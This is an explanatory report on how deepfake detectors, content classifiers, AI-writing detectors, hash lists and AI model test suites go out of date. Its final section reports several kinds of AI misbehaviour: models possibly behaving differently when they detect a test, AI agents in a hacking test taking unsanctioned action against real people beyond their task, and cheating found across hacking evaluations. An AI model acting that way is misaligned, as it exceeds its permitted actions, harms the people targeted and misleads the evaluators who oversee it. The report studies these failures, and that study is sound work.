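A missing record is weak evidence that a file is fake. Most existing photographs and videos don't have one, and a genuine recording from a witness's old phone could lack one just as a fake made with a private generator could. An election office could use watermarks to identify many fakes from mainstream services quickly and cheaply, but it would still need a detector for the rest, which are likely to include those whose makers tried hardest to avoid being caught. It would also have to update its watermark reader when companies change their watermarks or attackers learn to forge them.

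## DARPA's deepfake detectors, from program start to a test in 2025

From 2016 to 2024, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded research on detecting fake media. A year after the work ended, a team at Purdue University ran three of the resulting detectors on political images from social media. Two did about as well as guessing, and one did worse.

There is good evidence that one of the three detectors went out of date, although it also had trouble with compressed images from the start. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

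### The first detectors, 2016 to 2021

DARPA's Media Forensics program, or MediFor, began in 2016. According to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, it aimed to detect altered images and videos automatically by finding inconsistencies in lighting, shadows, geometry, metadata and file history.

MediFor also helped fund a detector of AI-generated images, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) described in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They tested whether a detector trained on one generator could recognize images from others. They trained a network on 720,000 images, half real and half from a GAN called ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators. It did well on most of them and on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote the paper. But it did no better than chance on photographs of faces altered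 in Photoshop. They expected the approach to work on future generators that used similar building blocks.

DARPA was already planning a second program, Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, and briefed potential bidders in August 2019 (Turek, *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, 2019). The program started in 2020, and DARPA announced the research teams in March 2021, 19 months after the briefing (DARPA, 2021). Four teams, led by the software company Kitware, Purdue, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, were to develop detection and attribution tools. Lockheed Martin was to build a prototype that assembled the evidence for analysts.

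DARPA planned for new generators. It hired the chip maker NVIDIA to supply them and PAR Government Systems to run regular, large evaluations. In one exercise, the teams had to detect images from NVIDIA's new StyleGAN3 without training on any of them, and some results were encouraging.

### Diffusion generators arrive in 2022

Diffusion generators spread in 2022, about halfway through SemaFor, with the release of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. DARPA later cited an estimate that people had created an average of 34 million AI images a day between DALL-E 2's launch and August 2023.

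DARPA soon had evidence of what this meant for its older detectors. With some of the agency's money, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, tested Wang and colleagues' detector and three others on both kinds of generator. They used images straight from each generator, then versions that they had cropped, resized and compressed to imitate social media. Averaging their results for Wang and colleagues' detector by type of generator gives these figures, with 50% equal to guessing:

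| Generators | AUC, original images | AUC, resized and compressed | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, resized and compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProGAN, used in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four other GANs | 96% | 86% | 64% | 54% |
| Five diffusion generators | 67% | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The fall in AUC from 96% to 67% is strong evidence that the new generators had made the detector out of date. At the standard threshold, however, the detector's accuracy was already barely better than guessing on compressed images from any GAN except ProGAN. That includes images from StyleGAN2, which is as old as the detector. An office that relied on the detector's classifications would therefore have had poor results with social media images even in 2019.

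A 2021 detector, also trained only on ProGAN images, averaged an AUC of 83% on the compressed diffusion images, compared with 64% for Wang and colleagues' detector. The 2021 detector's network preserved more fine detail, and its developers had altered the training images more heavily. The weakness of Wang and colleagues' detector was therefore partly in its design, and new training data might not have been the only way to improve it.

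The 2021 detector's accuracy on these images was still close to 50%. Corvi and colleagues combined it with a copy trained on diffusion images, then recalibrated the scores using two real and two fake images for each generator. Average accuracy over all 12 generators rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. This repair takes little effort, but an office would need to know which generators its fakes came from.

### The bet on meaningful mistakes

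SemaFor's name refers to semantics, or meaning. DARPA's *SemaFor* argues that forgers can often fool detectors that rely on statistical traces, but that generators also make semantic mistakes, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. A forger would have to get every such detail right, while a defender would need to find only one or a few errors.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because real pictures also contain oddities, such as mismatched earrings. Suppose a tool runs 20 independent checks, each of which wrongly flags 1% of real images. If failing one check is enough for an image to be flagged, the tool will flag about 18% of real images. Requiring two or three failures would reduce the false alarms, but a forger could then make a mistake without being caught.

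Generators also make fewer of these mistakes. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues noted that shadows and reflections in diffusion images were often inconsistent, but expected new generators to fix this soon. DARPA's fiscal 2025 budget documents still described generators as prone to semantic errors. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026), written by the organizers of a 2025 video detection contest, reports that new generators increasingly defeat traditional semantic checks.

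Most of the leading teams in that contest trained their detectors on nearly the opposite of DARPA's premise. They passed real images or videos through part of a generator, which reproduced the same content but added its own traces. Since both versions showed the same scene, the detector couldn't tell them apart by meaning and had to learn the traces.

The premise has held up better when applied to context. For example, a better generator can produce a more convincing video of a politician at an event, but it can't change the fact that the politician died the year before. The researchers who assembled Purdue's test material used clues like this. But a tool that automates this check needs current knowledge of the world, which can also go out of date.

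### A public catalog, short challenges and two handovers

SemaFor and MediFor had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods" by March 2024, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). The agency announced a public catalog to share some of them as open-source tools with companies, researchers and other agencies.

DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* has 17 entries and lists its last update as 19 March 2024, five days after the announcement. The source code for four audio detectors is still marked "to be published soon". One entry is for a tool that identifies which GAN made an image and, according to the entry, was trained on data that predates StyleGAN3 and diffusion generators. Another tool uses Wang and colleagues' approach and ProGAN images. Wang and colleagues had released their own code much earlier, but an agency that first found the method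 in the catalog would have got it more than four years after the original paper.

The catalog lacked some of the newer work. Kitware said in *Open Source Tools for Fighting Disinformation* that it had recently developed methods for diffusion images and planned to add more advanced techniques.

DARPA also launched the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations, or AI FORCE, a series of public contests for detectors. DARPA's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* describes a plan to publish new tasks "in 4-week increments". The 2024 schedule was close to that:

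| Challenge | Dates in 2024 | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 May to 30 June | Tell AI-generated images from real ones |
| 2 | 3 to 26 June | Identify the model that made an image |
| 3 | July | Tell whether the person shown in a synthetic video is also the one controlling it |
| 4 | August | Tell AI-generated audio from real audio |

Organizers could add a new generator to the next challenge within weeks, compared with the delivery lags of 12 to 23 months estimated earlier. But an agency that wanted to use a successful entry would still have to buy and maintain it.

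SemaFor ended in September 2024. Six months later, DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, to manage AI FORCE and award research grants. UL Research Institutes' *Keeping Pace with Rapid Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence* also emphasizes challenges and conferences. These efforts kept the research community going, but running contests does not retrain the detectors in the catalog.

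In May 2025, eight months after SemaFor ended, Aptima (2025) announced a DARPA contract to make media forensics tools available to users. Aptima had led testing and evaluation for SemaFor. Its new tasks include finding markets for the technology and developing prototypes for use outside classified or military settings, Biometric Update reports.

DARPA said it was also transferring SemaFor technology to the US government, so agencies may have newer versions than those in the public catalog.

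### Purdue's test on political images and videos

In *Fit for Purpose?*, published in October 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. People had shared this material on social media since 2018, and most of the fakes dated from 2023 and 2024. Ten professional labelers judged each item. Experts on political deepfakes then reviewed every item that the labelers substantially disagreed on or that at least one of them had called real.

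The team tested 12 academic detectors, three SemaFor detectors, nine commercial tools and ten general-purpose AI models, without retraining any of them. The results list Wang and colleagues' detector as CNNDetection. The academic and SemaFor detectors accept only images, so the team gave them ten frames from each video. The table includes some of the better results from the other groups.

| Tool | Type | Image AUC | Fake images passed as real | Video AUC | Fake videos passed as real |
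| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNNDetection | DARPA-supported | 42.5% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 97.2% |
| KitwareDetector | DARPA-supported | 57.2% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 100% |
| GANattribution | DARPA-supported | 29.8% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 25.9% |
| SRM | Academic | 74.8% | 18.5% | 69.8% | 3.8% |
| PG-FDD | Academic | 65.5% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 4.5% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 95.8% | 5.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
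| AI or Not | Commercial | 95.0% | 12.0% | 59.4% | 17.0% |
| Hive Moderation | Commercial | 94.5% | 18.5% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | General AI model | 96.6% | 18.0% | 85.3% | 36.9% |

Among the academic detectors, SRM had the best AUC on images and PG-FDD had the best on videos. A fourth commercial tool, Is It AI, reached 96.2% on images. All three commercial tools that accepted videos did worse on them than on images, and AI or Not did only slightly better than guessing. GANattribution missed relatively few fake videos, but its figures imply that it flagged about 74% of the real videos as well as about 74% of the fakes.

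The paper calls the share of fakes passed as real the "false acceptance rate". Hive passed 66% of the fake videos and judged 44.5% of all the videos correctly, so it must have been right about at least nine in ten of the real ones. Lin and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they treat Hive's high rate as a tendency to flag real videos as fake.

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection here because most of the items are fake. The AI model LLaVA-v1.5-13B labeled everything fake and was still right about 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. On the combined set, only one of the 15 academic and DARPA-supported detectors was more accurate than a baseline that always answers "fake". Four of the nine commercial tools beat that baseline on images, and none of the three tested on videos did.

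AUC avoids this problem because the baseline scores only 50%, but calculating it requires a reasonable number of real images. Lin and colleagues report 18 real images in their text, while LLaVA's accuracy is consistent with 32. The results for the DARPA-supported detectors are consistent with a smaller set of 173 fakes and 15 real images, perhaps because the team dropped pictures in which its software found no face.

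The test had only 15 real images, so each one accounts for almost seven points of AUC. By a standard approximation, the margin of error for the three DARPA-supported detectors is about 15 points either way. CNNDetection and KitwareDetector therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, while GANattribution probably did worse than guessing. The share of fakes they missed is much more certain because it doesn't depend on the real images. KitwareDetector, for example, detected one of 173 fake images.

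### Were the detectors out of date?

Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. The DARPA-supported detectors had been trained on a limited set of generators under controlled conditions, and they might no longer receive updates because SemaFor had ended. The team concludes that detectors developed only a few years ago appear "largely obsolete".

The end of SemaFor can't explain much of the detectors' failure, because the program was still running when most of the fakes in the test appeared, and the detectors were already old by then. CNNDetection dates from 2019, and Lin and colleagues date KitwareDetector to 2021. GANattribution's training data predates diffusion generators. If a lack of updates caused the failures, that lack began while DARPA was still paying for the research.

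Narrow training data is a better explanation, but the test can't separate its effect from those of the other possible causes. The test's fakes included memes, cartoons and simple edits as well as AI-generated pictures. In 2019, CNNDetection had already failed on photographs altered in Photoshop. If it failed on edited photographs again in 2025, that was because it was unsuited to them, not because it was old. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many of these detectors targeted particular kinds of manipulation, and that poor results don't necessarily mean poor design.

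The 12 academic detectors had a great advantage in their training data, a 2025 collection of faces from many generators. Even so, their average image AUC was only 64%, and the lowest was 49%. Recent data evidently didn't prepare them well for political images, which often show several people or have changes outside the face. Retraining CNNDetection on the same collection would have shown much more clearly how far its old data hurt its performance.

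The best commercial results fit the idea that regular updates help, since Lin and colleagues note that such companies typically maintain their products. However, the other five commercial image tools had AUCs between 39% and 86%, so buying a maintained product doesn't guarantee a good one. Many of the images had also been public for at least a year before the September 2025 tests. If companies had trained on some of them, their tools would score better in these tests than on new fakes.

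The Purdue test has no matching results on older material, but Corvi and colleagues' study provides some for CNNDetection. The detector's AUC was high on several GANs and much lower on diffusion generators, so it did go out of date. It was also unreliable on compressed images at its usual threshold and unsuitable for Photoshop edits, and training it on diffusion images would not necessarily have fixed these problems. Age is also a likely cause of GANattribution's failure, given its training data, and a plausible cause of KitwareDetector's, but neither has a comparable earlier result.

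Three image detectors also can't represent hundreds of methods. The test didn't cover SemaFor's audio and text tools, its prototype for analysts, or any newer versions that agencies received.

### What lasted

DARPA's most lasting contribution may be the testing and the research groups it supported. DSRI has since sponsored a series of contests called SAFE, in which competitors can't see the test material. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) used 21,000 recordings, with synthetic speech from 17 generators. In the 2025 video contest, 12 teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days, and the organizers tested them on 6,000 videos, including synthetic ones from 13 generators.

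Trapeznikov and colleagues included an older detector, trained on earlier video generators, for comparison. Its AUC was 74%, compared with 93% for the best entry. After compression, blurring and other common changes, the figures fell to 64% and 82%. No entry worked well when the false alarm rate was kept below 1%, so even the winner would produce too many false alarms for an office screening videos on a large scale.

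The best entry came from the University of Naples Federico II, whose researchers had done the DARPA-funded diffusion study in 2022. They had trained the detector on four generators, none of which appeared in the contest, so its result is further evidence that a well-designed detector can handle some unfamiliar fakes. By then the group had other support. *Seeing What Matters* (2025), which describes the detector's method, acknowledges European Union funding. Two former SemaFor contractors, Aptima and Systems & Technology Research, helped organize the contest.

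The series continued in 2026 with a contest on finding edits in images. Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) reports that the university's team won. These contests provide much newer evidence than the catalog, but they don't necessarily give agencies a tool. Teams in the video contest didn't have to share their code or explain their methods, so an agency that wanted the best detector would have to ask the team that built it.

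## Content classifiers in public use: extremist video, student writing and child abuse images

The UK Home Office got a classifier for extremist videos from a small company after about nine months of development. California's public universities didn't have to buy their AI-writing detector, because the vendor added it to software they already used. Slow purchasing therefore can't explain the later doubts about either tool. Tools against child abuse images have a different problem, because a list of digital fingerprints can stay valid for decades but doesn't detect new images.

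### The Home Office's extremist-video classifier

In 2017, the Home Office wanted to prove to technology companies that software could find Islamic State propaganda automatically. It contributed £600,000 to a project to build a classifier, according to HuffPost UK's *Who Are ASI Data Science*. The contractor, a London start-up now called Faculty, trained the classifier on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. In February 2018, the Home Office announced in *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* that the classifier detected 94% of the group's propaganda with "99.995% accuracy".

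Accuracy here means the share of harmless videos that the classifier leaves alone, so the false alarm rate is 0.005%, or 50 in every million harmless uploads. YouTube then received about five million uploads a day, according to Faculty's *Home Office*. That makes 250 false alarms a day, few enough for one moderator to check. A TechCrunch report, reposted in Protothema's *UK outs extremism blocking tool* (2018), estimated 50,000 false alarms a day at Facebook, but it assumed a billion posts, many of which wouldn't be videos.

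As with deepfakes, flags are less reliable when the material is rare. If 100 of a million uploads were propaganda, about two thirds of the classifier's flags would be right. If only ten were propaganda, about one in six flags would be right.

YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider the technology feasible only at a false alarm rate of 0.005%. Faculty needed hundreds of thousands of videos to measure such a low rate, so it spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand uploaded each hour. Even in a sample of 300,000, a measured rate of 0.005% means only 15 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.008%.

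The company's false alarm rate doesn't show how well the classifier detects later propaganda, because it is calculated only from harmless videos. Software that never flagged anything would have a false alarm rate of zero. The relevant measure is recall, the share of propaganda the classifier detects, and the 94% recall figure came from propaganda that existed by early 2018. The Home Office didn't publish how that figure was calculated.

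Recall may have held up fairly well at first. Tom Drew, who was the Home Office's head of data and innovation, expected propagandists to change whatever the software detected. The developers therefore transcribed and classified the speech in each video, as well as using images and sound. A group can easily change its music or logo, but dropping its call to violence would defeat the purpose of the video.

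The look of the propaganda has since changed. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a news bulletin with AI-generated characters that appeared on a pro-Islamic State server after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Two months later, Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI tools to make a bulletin claiming responsibility for an attack in Afghanistan. A classifier that relied on familiar faces and filming styles might miss these videos, while one that relied on the spoken message might catch them. According to 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders*, supporters still avoid moderation in much the same ways, such as using code words and hijacked channels. No test of the 2018 classifier on this newer material appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the tool is out of date.

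Its use is also poorly documented. In techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), Faculty, the vendor, says that the major platforms had built their own models and that law enforcement was the main user of this one. Faculty also says it had extended the model to al-Qaeda propaganda and to audio, images and text. There seems to be no official public record of when it made these updates, or of how many platforms ever used the model.

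The Home Office may have cared less about the software than about its effect on the companies, and Faculty credits the project with pushing them to act. But Facebook said on the day of the announcement that its automated systems already found 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed. (That isn't recall, since it leaves out whatever Facebook never found.)

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has since contracted for a twelve-month subscription to a platform from the organization Tech Against Terrorism (Ofcom, *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform*, 2026). A subscription gives the buyer a reason to check every year whether the tool is current, though it doesn't guarantee that it is.

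### AI-writing detectors at California State University

AI detectors judge whether a student used AI, and colleges use them much like content classifiers, to sort permitted work from suspected cheating. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) links OpenAI's withdrawals of detectors to persistent inaccuracy and evidence of bias. A tool can have both faults when it is first released.

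Turnitin, which already supplied the California State University system with a plagiarism checker, switched on AI detection for all its customers in 2023 as a free trial. When the trial ended on 1 June 2024, San Francisco State, one of the system's campuses, lost the feature. Alvarado (2024) told the university's staff in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*.

The system had already signed a new contract in March 2024. The plagiarism checker cost $2.59 per student one year and $2.71 the next, according to CalMatters' *Turnitin charged some California colleges 3 times more* (2025). Only six campuses chose the version with AI detection, which cost $3.05 and then $3.19. Turnitin then offered a discount for a system-wide purchase. The chancellor's office paid about $100,200, and 16 more campuses got the detector at $3.12 per student, 41 cents more than the plagiarism checker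 alone.

The system has spent over $6 million on Turnitin's products in seven years. CalMatters doesn't report how long the 2024 contract runs, but it found that the University of California, Berkeley, part of a separate system, was partway through a ten-year, $1.2 million contract. Many generations of AI models can appear in ten years, so the colleges depend on the vendor to keep the detector current.

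### How Turnitin updates its detector

Turnitin installs updates for all its customers, who don't have to change any settings. The release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* list updates to improve recall in October 2025 and February 2026. Earlier updates came more slowly. In December 2023, the detector began to recognize AI text that a student had run through paraphrasing software. The notes don't show the English detector covering another new kind of AI text until August 2025, when it was extended to text from "bypassers", programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection.

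The notes also make it possible to estimate a delivery lag. The Japanese detector came out on 2 April 2025, and the newest model in its training data was a version of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024. Its data were almost eight months old at release, even though it needed no agency approval. Turnitin trained the Spanish detector of September 2024 on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the first improvement listed in the notes came 20 months later.

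An update doesn't change old reports. If an instructor checked an essay in January 2026 and wants it checked with the February update, someone has to submit it again. Two students who handed in similar work a month apart could therefore get different scores.

### Detectors can fail at a single model release

A detector can work well on a dozen new AI models and then miss almost everything from the next one, according to the main finding of *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. Each model condensed an abstract into key points, then expanded the points into a new abstract.

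The researchers then trained detectors on different selections of the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

| Rewrites used in training | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| From the model under test | Median of 99.9% |
| From the same company's earlier models | At least 85% for 18 of 20 models, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| From GPT-4 only | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model |
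| From Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only | 86% for Qwen3.8 |

A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by the next model, Muse-Glimmer. If a model like that came out the day after a six-monthly update, the detector would miss nearly all of its rewrites for six months.

Word choice explains much of the pattern. For each pair of models, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

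JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models share no words. The larger it was, the worse detectors trained on one model did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two models whose vocabulary had moved furthest from any predecessor. A vendor could calculate this from sample texts soon after a release and decide whether to retest its detector, though a correlation among 23 models doesn't guarantee a warning about the next one.

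Retraining has drawbacks even when fresh examples are available. The team first ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

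The researchers also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that a leading AI conference has used to screen submissions. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A model's release date was not significantly linked to the share of its rewrites that Pangram missed, which fits the earlier finding for images that unfamiliarity matters more than age. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, and the newer one may do better.

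These results may not carry over to Turnitin or to student essays. In August 2025, Turnitin said in *You've asked and we've listened* that its detector could recognize text from GPT-5 without specific training on it. This may be true, since detectors often work on unfamiliar models, but colleges need an independent test before they can rely on it.

The available test of Turnitin is small. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through it, some written by people, some by AI and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays but had trouble with the mixed ones. Even if people had written all 81, a detector with a 2% false alarm rate would have had about a one in five chance of flagging none of them.

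### Why some universities switched it off

Most of the universities that have explained their decision were worried about false accusations rather than new AI models. Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026) notes that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through it in one semester. A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 wrong flags if every piece was human-written, and fewer otherwise. A third of the university's hearing board cases about AI use from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence.

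Davis also described a "cat and mouse game" between detectors and software that disguises AI text, which bears more directly on how detectors go out of date. Del Casino (2026) told faculty at San José State, a Cal State campus, in *Academic Integrity Policy* that detectors "have become less effective over time", but gave no figures. The university has kept Turnitin but forbids penalties based on its AI reports alone. It is also piloting a Turnitin product that shows how a student drafted an essay, a method that depends less on recognizing the style of any particular model.

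Part of the problem at Colorado State University was that Turnitin's AI writing detector arrived too soon. The university's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* criticises Turnitin for not explaining how it reached its scores, giving instructors no way to turn them off and forcing the university to work to the company's timetable. Automatic delivery avoided a purchasing delay but left staff no time to test the detector and write rules for it first.

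False alarms are becoming harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, rarely flagged admissions essays from before ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the writers may have used AI, so nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong. Testers can be sure that people wrote the older texts, but students' writing may have changed since then, so the human examples can go out of date as well as the AI ones.

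Fresh student work would help a vendor keep its classifier up to date, but universities may refuse to provide it. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Turnitin proposed new terms that would let it use student submissions to develop AI tools, then postponed them until at least 1 September 2027. The University of Southampton's *Turnitin* gives this plan as the university's reason for not renewing its contract with the company. Turnitin says it trains a classifier to recognize AI text, not a model that writes, but this may not reassure students who don't want the company to use their essays at all.

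### Fingerprints of child abuse images

The University of Westminster is also leaving Turnitin, a plagiarism checker it described as "largely ineffective" against students who use generative AI (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*). A plagiarism checker looks for passages that match existing texts, and an AI model can write an essay that matches none. Fingerprint lists of known child abuse images similarly fail to match new ones.

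A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. With the strictest kind, changing one pixel produces a completely different code. Platforms and police therefore also use perceptual fingerprints, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down. In each row, the software compares each square with the one to its right and records a 1 if the left square is brighter and a 0 otherwise. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows give a 64-digit code.

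The software compares an upload's code with each code on a list of known abuse images and counts the digits that differ. It might report a match if ten or fewer differ. A compressed copy of a listed picture might differ in three or four digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If the digits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. But with a million codes on the list, about 1% of harmless pictures would match at least one, so a large system needs longer codes or a stricter limit.

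An entry on the list doesn't go out of date, because the original picture never changes. A code from 2010 still matches copies of the same photograph in 2026. But a newly generated picture has no entry until a person finds it, confirms what it shows and adds its code, and by then its maker may have generated thousands more.

A fingerprint tool can therefore catch a smaller share of abuse images even if it still matches known images as well as before. If it catches 95% of copies of known images, and nine in ten abuse images in circulation are known, it catches about 86% of the total. If newly generated images reduce the known share to half, it catches about 48%.

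A classifier can catch some new images because it learns what abuse images have in common. But it makes mistakes on unfamiliar material, and people have to review what it flags. Training one is unusually difficult because possessing the images is generally a crime and few organizations can lawfully hold a collection. In 2022, Faculty suggested that its propaganda model could also be used against child sexual abuse material. Experience with extremist video might help the developers, but they would need entirely different training examples.

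Police also need to know whether a new image shows a real child who needs help. Fingerprint lists and abuse classifiers cannot determine this, so investigators may also want a detector of AI-generated images, which can lose accuracy as generators change. The most dangerous mistake would be to label a real photograph as AI-generated, because officers might then stop looking for the child. An agency should set the detector's threshold to limit this mistake, even if officers then spend time on images that turn out to be synthetic.

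In September 2025, Jess Phillips, a UK Home Office minister, was asked how well AI tools prevent online child sexual abuse. She pointed to the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the Home Office had led with partners including the Alan Turing Institute to develop and evaluate detection tools.

### Examples, definitions and new kinds of material

Retraining a classifier on newer examples is the right fix only if its category still fits. The Home Office's classifier was built to detect propaganda from one group, so if it missed a far-right video in 2018, that was because the original definition excluded such videos, not because the classifier was out of date. Faculty widened the definition when it added al-Qaeda. Within the original category, the training examples are the part most likely to be out of date, especially those used to train the classifier to recognise how the videos looked.

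The examples AI-writing detectors rely on clearly go out of date, sometimes with a single model release. The definition of cheating has also become less settled. At San José State, instructors decide whether and how students may use AI, so the same essay can be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another. A perfect detector could establish that AI had rewritten a paragraph, but the instructor would still have to decide whether the rules allowed it.

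A fingerprint list has neither problem, since its examples stay valid and its category is copies of listed images. But the kind of material in circulation has changed. Adding entries faster would catch more copies, but an agency has to run a second tool alongside the list to find newly generated images.

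## How tests of AI models stop being informative

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network to test how well AI models can hack. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Five months is much shorter than the delivery lags of 12 to 23 months estimated earlier, so an evaluation suite can go out of date almost at once even without procurement delays.

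### How a suite goes out of date

The best-known problem is saturation, when the top models pass nearly every test. Questions can also leak into training data, and models can gain abilities that the tests don't cover. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. AISI is studying this possibility, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

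Leakage happens because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If this text includes a test suite's questions and answers, a model can pass by remembering them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on its own and has memorized a random 30% of all the answers. It scores 72%, because it also remembers the answers to 30% of the questions it can't solve. A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the suite tests for dangerous knowledge, but it can make a model look safer than it is if the suite tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, which is a worse mistake for a regulator.

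OpenAI found signs that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix faults in real software, had leaked into training data. Scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects in training (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026). Some of the automatic checks also rejected correct solutions.

ExploitBench may have a similar problem. It measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and UK AISI and CAISI used it in their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Leakage could explain the gap, since people have had longer to publish explanations of the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. A tester could check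 by running both versions on an older model whose training data ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did worse on the new version, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

New abilities can require a different kind of test. AISI first questioned models in a chat, then gave them "capture the flag" challenges, in which they must exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve something hidden. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level challenges test skills only in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. A perfect score on the challenges would therefore not show whether a model could carry out a whole attack, so AISI built simulated networks to test this.

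AISI discovered another gap in its tests by accident. During a test of hacking ability that it disclosed in August 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI needed to test whether agents would stay within their instructions, which harder hacking tasks would not have shown. By late September, it had published a new evaluation of whether models carry out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a pass doesn't always mean that the model did the task.

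### How much a nearly perfect score can tell you

A standard logistic model of test questions gives the chance, p, that an AI model passes a question:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, p is 0.5. The question's information, which determines how precisely a tester can estimate θ from the result, is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98, or about one-thirteenth as much.

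With n equally difficult questions, the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). The next table shows how many questions a tester needs to match the precision of 100 questions that the model passes half the time.

| Chance of passing | Information per question | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
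| 98% | 0.020 | 1,276 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

Suppose a new model has three times the old model's odds of passing each question. If the old model passed 50 out of 100, the new one should pass about 75. If the old model passed 98, the new one should pass about 99.3, and a single mistake in the answer key could hide the improvement.

The formula gives the same information at 2% as at 98%, so a suite that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. Developers can make a suite last longer by including questions that range widely in difficulty, but then they will learn little about any particular model from many of them.

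### How common saturation is

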